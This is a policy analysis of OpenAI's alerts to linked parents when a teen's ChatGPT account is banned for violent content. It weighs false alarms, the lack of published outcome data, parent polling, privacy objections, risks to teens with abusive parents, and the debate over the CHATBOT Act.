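Like school scanners, OpenAI's systems look for a rare danger in a huge amount of ordinary writing by teenagers, who joke about killing each other and write stories for English class. Jokes and homework are therefore likely to be among the most common causes of false alarms at OpenAI too.

But the Lawrence figure is weak evidence about OpenAI's error rate. Gaggle flags many kinds of trouble at a low threshold and leaves the school to decide what matters. OpenAI alerts a parent about violence only after deciding that the case justifies closing the account, which should filter out most homework flagged by mistake. It would be fairer to compare Gaggle's alerts with OpenAI's internal flags, which parents never see. OpenAI's newer notices about ended chats are closer to Gaggle's approach.

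OpenAI's alerts compare less well with school monitoring when an alert is mistaken. School staff can usually read the flagged text, so if it's an essay, for example, they can see that and quickly drop the matter. A parent has only the account of a frightened or angry teenager.

Alerting a parent is also likely to have different consequences from alerting a school. A school may feel obliged to discipline the pupil or call the police, partly to protect itself. A parent can start by talking to the child and is less likely to have them arrested over a joke. But some parents are violent. One of the institute's invented teenagers told ChatGPT that her father would kill her if it contacted him, and an alert could put a real teen in that position in more danger. If the alert went to a school instead, a counsellor would have a chance to notice the danger.

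### What OpenAI has published about results

OpenAI does not appear to have published how many violence-ban alerts it has sent, how many were mistaken, or what happened afterwards. It hasn't done so for its self-harm alerts either. Torney and Radesky had pointed out in August that outsiders did not know how long notifications took to reach parents or how often the system failed to send one. They worried that unreliable alerts could give parents a false sense of safety.

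OpenAI acknowledges on its help pages, in general terms, that the alerts have limits. The page it had up at the start of August 2026 included the sentence "No system is perfect." By late November, OpenAI was warning that the notifications "are not real-time monitoring" and may not identify every concern. Parents can't tell from these statements whether the alerts miss one serious case in a hundred or most of them.

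OpenAI's October report on teen use shows that the company can measure what follows an intervention. It includes how often teens stopped chatting within five minutes of a break reminder. For the violence-ban alert, the equivalent data would be how many alerts OpenAI delivered, how quickly it delivered them, how many bans it later reversed, and whether parents said the alert had helped. OpenAI must already have most of the data for the first three.

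It would be much harder to establish whether the alerts prevent violence, even with OpenAI's full cooperation. Suppose 1 percent of banned teens would seriously hurt someone without an alert, and an alert halved that risk. A trial would need about 4,700 banned teens whose parents got an alert and 4,700 whose parents did not to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the risk without an alert were 0.1 percent, it would need about 47,000 in each group. It would also be hard to defend withholding alerts from half the parents.

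OpenAI may be better able to test its notices about ended chats and temporary suspensions, because it is introducing them gradually. If it chooses at random which linked parents get them first, it could compare how often their teens are later banned with how often the other linked teens are. Bans are far more common than attacks, so a smaller study might be enough. Fewer bans wouldn't necessarily mean the notices had worked, though, because a teen whose parent has just received one could take the same conversation to another chatbot.

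## How parents, privacy advocates and safety experts responded

Very few people outside OpenAI responded publicly to the violence-ban alert. The only direct endorsement seems to be from Vidhya Ramalingam of Moonshot, the firm OpenAI had consulted. No parents' group, bereaved family, privacy organisation or child-safety charity appears to have spoken for or against it, though many have views on the wider question of whether a chatbot company should watch what teenagers write and tell their parents.

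### Responses to the July change

In her statement in OpenAI's July 16 post, Ramalingam said that parents play a critical role in protecting teens online and need the right information to do it. She thought that telling them about a serious concern would give families "the chance to step in early and seek help", and she called the alert "one of many measures that will be needed". She works on preventing violence, which gives her opinion some weight, but her firm had advised on the feature and OpenAI chose what to print. Engadget quoted no other outside expert.

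Among child-safety groups, Common Sense Media came closest to responding, and it has grown more critical. It advised OpenAI on the original parental controls, which Robbie Torney called "a good starting point" in September 2025. After testing them, it rated ChatGPT high-risk. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026, Torney and Radesky supported the idea of a separate version for minors but wanted evidence that its safeguards worked. They asked about linked accounts, late or missing alerts, and how well OpenAI could identify teens who were logged out or had lied about their age.

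They mentioned the alerts about self-harm and disordered eating but not the violence-ban alert, which was then a month old. Their questions also apply to that alert. In October, after tests of the other alerts gave disappointing results, the Youth AI Safety Institute called on OpenAI to pause marketing ChatGPT for Teens.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, didn't discuss OpenAI's new alert in its July 31 critique of the CHATBOT Act, a US Senate bill on how parents should oversee their children's use of chatbots. The Center for Democracy and Technology doesn't seem to have commented on the alert either.

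People who commented on the Tumbler Ridge shooting mostly focused on reporting to the police. Jay Edelson, the lead attorney for the families, told Bond in September that decisions by people at OpenAI had destroyed many lives. The families complain that the company didn't alert law enforcement. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic that works on internet policy, argued that OpenAI had yet to turn its promises to Canada into concrete plans, and that Canada needed enforceable obligations. In The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026), Jennifer Granick of the American Civil Liberties Union predicted more lawsuits over when a chatbot company must report a user to the police.

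### OpenAI's case

OpenAI accepts that its aims conflict. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, published in September 2025, Sam Altman wrote that the company would try to contact the parents of a minor who was thinking of suicide, and would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent. OpenAI has since committed to putting teen safety first, "even when it may conflict with other goals".

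OpenAI defends the July alert as a way to warn parents while respecting teens' privacy, since the trigger is meant to be narrow and the parent learns little. It made the same argument for self-harm alerts in *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (October 2025), promising to share only what parents or emergency responders need to protect the teen.

In 2025, OpenAI argued that a mistaken alert about self-harm is better than silence. That argument applies only partly to violence. Silence could lead to a death in either case, but a parent who hears about violence may start by accusing their child, while parents will usually want to comfort a child who may be suicidal.

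The case for telling parents is in one respect stronger when the alert is about violence, because OpenAI has already punished the teen by closing the account, and a parent who knows about the ban can help appeal it if it was a mistake.

### What parents and teens want

A large majority of American parents support the idea of alerts, at least when a poll describes it in one sentence. The National Parents Union, a network of parents' organisations, surveyed parents of public school pupils twice in the months before OpenAI introduced the alert. In its *NPU Poll* (2026), released on March 5, 85 percent of 1,511 parents said the law should require chatbots to alert parents if a child asks about harmful or illegal behaviour. Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning parents answered almost identically.

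The second survey ran from May 28 to June 1 and had 1,527 respondents, with a margin of error of 2.7 percentage points. According to the National Parents Union's *May 2026 Survey Topline* (2026), parents gave these answers when asked what the law should require of chatbots:

| Requirement | Should be required | Should not | Unsure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alert parents if a minor talks or asks about doing something "potentially harmful or illegal" | 90% | 5% | 5% |
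| Warn minors before showing sensitive content | 89% | 5% | 6% |
| Let parents limit the topics | 84% | 7% | 9% |
| Let parents see the conversations | 83% | 8% | 9% |
| Make minors get a parent's permission first | 81% | 10% | 8% |

Since 90 percent of the parents wanted alerts and 83 percent wanted access to the chats, at least 73 percent wanted both. OpenAI sends parents the alert without the chats, which is less than most of these parents want the law to require.

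The 90 percent figure is weaker support for OpenAI's alert than it looks. The question covered far more than violence and would include a 15-year-old asking how to get into a bar. It didn't mention false alarms or what a teenager might lose. The respondents also included parents of children as young as five, who may have answered with a small child in mind. The National Parents Union itself campaigns for parental notification and used the March results to oppose a bill in Congress that it considered too weak.

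Parents differ in how much they want to be told. A week before OpenAI's July 16 post, the conservative think tank America First Policy Institute published *Child Safety Through Parental Authority*. The paper says some parents want a notification only for self-harm "or something similarly egregious". OpenAI's approach would probably suit those parents best.

No published survey appears to have asked teenagers whether a chatbot should alert their parents. The nearest evidence is about privacy more generally. Common Sense Media (2026) found that 76 percent of 12- to 17-year-olds and 84 percent of parents worried about AI misusing children's data. But a teen can worry much more about what a company does with their data than about what their parents find out, or the reverse.

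The Center for Democracy and Technology asked more directly about parents, though in relation to social media. *What Kids and Parents Want* explored how 45 parents and teens reacted to four kinds of safeguard, including parental access. CADE's *Center for Democracy & Technology study reveals gaps in child-safety policies* reports that such tools often clashed with families' privacy concerns and daily lives. The study is too small to show how common a view is, but it suggests that families may be less keen on monitoring when they have to think through how it would work at home.

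### The arguments for and against

#### Parents need to know early

Many parents don't know how much their children use AI. In Pew Research Center surveys reported in CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives*, about 64 percent of American teens said they used chatbots, while 51 percent of parents said their teen did. The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI, 2026), which OpenAI joined this year, found a similar gap among more than 4,000 American and Australian families. Thirty-eight percent of children said they had used generative AI in the past week, but only 27 percent of parents said their child had.

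Parents can't ask about conversations they don't know are happening. This is the best reason to expect an alert to tell many of them something new, and it fits Ramalingam's point about stepping in early.

Parents who don't know that their teen uses ChatGPT are very unlikely to have linked accounts, so the alert will mostly reach parents who were already paying attention. OpenAI also sends it only after closing the account, so it isn't a very early warning.

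#### An alert without the conversation is hard to judge

Parents' lack of access to the chats was controversial long before July 2026. *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage, "Treat us like adults"* (2025) described OpenAI's refusal to share chat logs and suggested that, besides protecting teens' privacy, it might spare parents from reading disturbing excerpts. The article also quoted a father's testimony about reading his child's chats with a chatbot that, he said, had "groomed" the child to take his own life. A parent in his position might have wanted to read the chats before the death, however disturbing they were.

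The CHATBOT Act would give parents much more than OpenAI's alerts do. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) presents the bill as a way to empower parents and says it would require a family account for any child under 13 who uses a chatbot. According to EFF, companies would have to offer parents of teenagers a family account with a "full record" of the teen's conversations and tools for analysing them.

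EFF replies that keeping such a record would be dangerous because hackers, identity thieves and people suing the family would have reason to want it, and it could be misused in a family dispute. The group also objects to treating a high school senior like an elementary school child.

This is a strong argument against a permanent archive that parents can search. It is a weaker argument against showing the parent of a banned teen the few lines that led to the ban, because OpenAI has already found and assessed those lines. The teen would lose some privacy, though far less than under the Senate bill. The parent could see whether the teen had written a threat or a short story, although the excerpt could still mislead if it left out ChatGPT's replies.

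#### Teens may stop confiding

Many young people tell chatbots things they find hard to say to anyone else. In the *Youth Perspectives Survey 2025* by Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, 29 percent of minors said they had turned to an AI chatbot or companion for sensitive or personal topics. Romantic feelings were a common subject.

Some teenagers with linked accounts may stop confiding in ChatGPT if they think it reports to their parents. *Towards Resilience and Autonomy-based Approaches for Adolescents Online Safety* (2025) cites earlier research which found that restrictive monitoring of teens' phones reduces their autonomy and damages trust between them and their parents. In December 2025, EFF described chat logs as deeply personal and argued that police should need a warrant to get them. EFF was writing about governments, but a teenager might well be more alarmed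 by attention from a parent than from the police.

After a family sued OpenAI over a suicide, Techdirt argued that public demands to hold the company liable had led it to announce plans to "spy on user conversations" and report users to law enforcement. By this reasoning, lawsuits over missed warnings give AI companies more reason to read what people write.

The best reply to the privacy objection is that OpenAI scans the chats of users of all ages for violence, whether or not they have a linked parent, so dropping the alert wouldn't give teens any more privacy from the company. The alert only means that a parent may also hear about a ban. But many teens won't know how narrow the trigger is, and what they believe about it will affect what they write. A girl may avoid asking about her sexuality because she has heard that ChatGPT "tells your parents", although OpenAI has never listed that subject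 as grounds for an alert.

A teen who stops telling ChatGPT about violent thoughts also becomes harder to help, because OpenAI has nothing to detect and the teen loses any chance of ChatGPT persuading them to talk to an adult.

#### An alert may endanger a teen at home

A 15-year-old might write that she will stab her stepfather if he hits her again. OpenAI could treat this as a threat of violence and ban her, and if her stepfather is the linked parent, he would get the alert.

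No organisation seems to have raised the danger that the July alert could pose to a teen with an abusive parent, but it's probably the most serious objection to the alert. OpenAI withholds the transcript, which protects the teen a little because the parent wouldn't read what the teen wrote about them. The parent would still learn that the teen had broken the rules on violence, and could demand to know why. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said whether its reviewers can hold back an alert when the conversation suggests that the parent is abusive.

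Linking is voluntary and either side can end it, but that may not be much help to a teenager with a controlling parent. The parent may have insisted on the link and will be notified if she removes it. She might be safer if she could name an aunt or a school counsellor to be alerted instead. OpenAI's trusted-contact feature works roughly this way, but teens can't use it.

These cases also complicate the argument that parents need to know. In many homes a parent is the person best placed to lock up a weapon, but if OpenAI alerts all of those parents, it will sometimes alert an abuser. Letting reviewers withhold an alert would reduce that danger, though they would have to guess at a family's situation from the teen's account alone.

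#### A mistaken ban may brand a child as violent

The alert is about a broken rule, but people can easily take it as a judgment of the child. Engadget said the new notifications were meant to let parents know "if their child might be a danger to others", a claim that isn't in OpenAI's sample message. If a journalist reading calmly draws that conclusion, a frightened parent probably will too.

A teenager banned over a horror story might then have to prove to their family that they never meant to hurt anyone. This could be difficult, because the parent has to weigh the teenager's account against OpenAI's and may no longer be able to see the chat. Even if OpenAI reverses the ban, a younger brother or an ex-husband's lawyer may already have heard about it.

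OpenAI's best answer is that the alert goes to one adult who knows the child, not to a school or the police. A conversation at home can then settle most misunderstandings. OpenAI could easily lower the risk further by saying in the alert that bans are sometimes wrong and by sending another message if it restores the account.

#### An optional link misses many of the families at risk

Teenagers with nobody looking out for them are unlikely to have a linked parent. *Towards Resilience and Autonomy-based Approaches* points out that foster children face greater risks online and often have no parent actively involved in keeping them safe there. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the existing tools for protecting children online as underused, hard to navigate and scattered across dozens of platforms.

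Safeguards can also fail families who are attentive. The America First Policy Institute describes an autistic boy in Texas, J.F., whose parents had banned social media at home and set his device to block any app rated above 12+. Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters, was rated 12+ in the App Store, so he could download it at 15. His mother sued the company in December 2024. The institute cites the case in arguing that the voluntary approach has failed.

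Some campaigners want to regulate the chatbot instead of relying on parents. EPIC, a privacy group, has written a model bill that treats chatbots as products. Its supporters include ParentsSOS, an organisation founded by parents who blame technology for their children's deaths. A 2026 study described in LSE's *More work needed for regulation to drive systemic change* found that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat had moved away from protecting children by default and towards tools such as parental controls. OpenAI wasn't one of the four, and it has recently added default protections for teens as well as alerts. Still, the study points to a risk that a company may offer parents a tool and then do less for children whose parents never use it.

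Making linking compulsory, the obvious remedy, would require OpenAI to work out who is a teenager and which adult is the parent. EFF warns that such rules push companies towards checking government IDs or scanning faces, and that scans inevitably make mistakes. In August, Proton, which sells privacy products, argued that ChatGPT for Teens could make age checks a normal condition of using AI. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, recommends a "child flag" system that wouldn't force chatbots to collect more personal information. It also favours parental controls that leave room for families to differ.

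#### A ban may push a teen somewhere worse

A teen banned from ChatGPT can open another chatbot within minutes, perhaps one with weaker safeguards and no alerts. Vaishnavi J (2025), who used to run youth policy at Meta and now advises companies on youth safety, raised a similar worry about rejections much milder than a permanent ban. In *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, she wrote that a lonely teenager who confides in a chatbot and gets a flat refusal may feel dismissed and look for comfort in "riskier corners of the internet".

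OPB's *Teens are having disturbing interactions with chatbots* (2025) advises parents that parental controls work only if the child has their own account. After a ban, a teen might still use ChatGPT without logging in or through a sister's account, and the parent's link to the banned account would not help in either case.

OpenAI can hardly let someone keep using ChatGPT to plan an attack, so this is mostly an argument about which conversations deserve a ban. It also makes the alert more valuable after a ban, because OpenAI can't see what the teen does elsewhere, but a parent can ask what they are using now and keep an eye on it. Temporary suspensions may be better in doubtful cases, because they give the teen a reason to return to a service where a parent might still get an alert.

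### Facts, and how much privacy a teenager is owed

If OpenAI's alerts reached every linked parent of a dangerous teen within minutes, and no parent got one because their child wrote a short story, Torney and Radesky's worry about false reassurance would mostly disappear for linked families. So would the fear of labeling an innocent child as dangerous. These are disagreements about facts, and OpenAI's own data could help settle them.

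OpenAI could also test whether teens stop confiding in ChatGPT, though this would be harder. It could compare how often they talk to ChatGPT about personal problems before and after linking to a parent. It would need a comparison group of unlinked teens, and it would have to account for families who link during a crisis, when a teen's conversations may be changing anyway. The danger to teens in abusive homes would be even harder to measure, because few of them would be free to report it.

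Even if the alerts worked perfectly, people could still disagree about how much a parent is entitled to know. EFF points out that a 17-year-old doesn't need a parent's permission to borrow a library book or look something up on Wikipedia, and sees no reason to treat a question to an AI differently. But most parents in the National Parents Union survey would let parents read the whole conversation.

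The two sides disagree less about violence than about most subjects. None of these groups appears to argue that a teen planning an attack should be able to hide it from their parents. EFF mainly objects to Congress imposing one system on every family, and says parents who want family accounts should be free to choose services that offer them. OpenAI's link is optional and doesn't show parents the chats, so it avoids much of what EFF dislikes about the Senate bill.

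The disagreement is sharper over milder events and older teens. Tech Policy Press' *The youth online safety movement needs to respect children's autonomy*, which is mostly about games, argues that controls should be proportionate, change with a child's age and encourage conversation between parent and child. As far as OpenAI has explained, it treats linked 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds the same. For something as minor as one ended chat, it could treat them differently, for example by giving a 17-year-old a day to tell a parent before it sends the notice. Such a delay would be a bad idea if the teen had threatened to attack a named classmate the next day.
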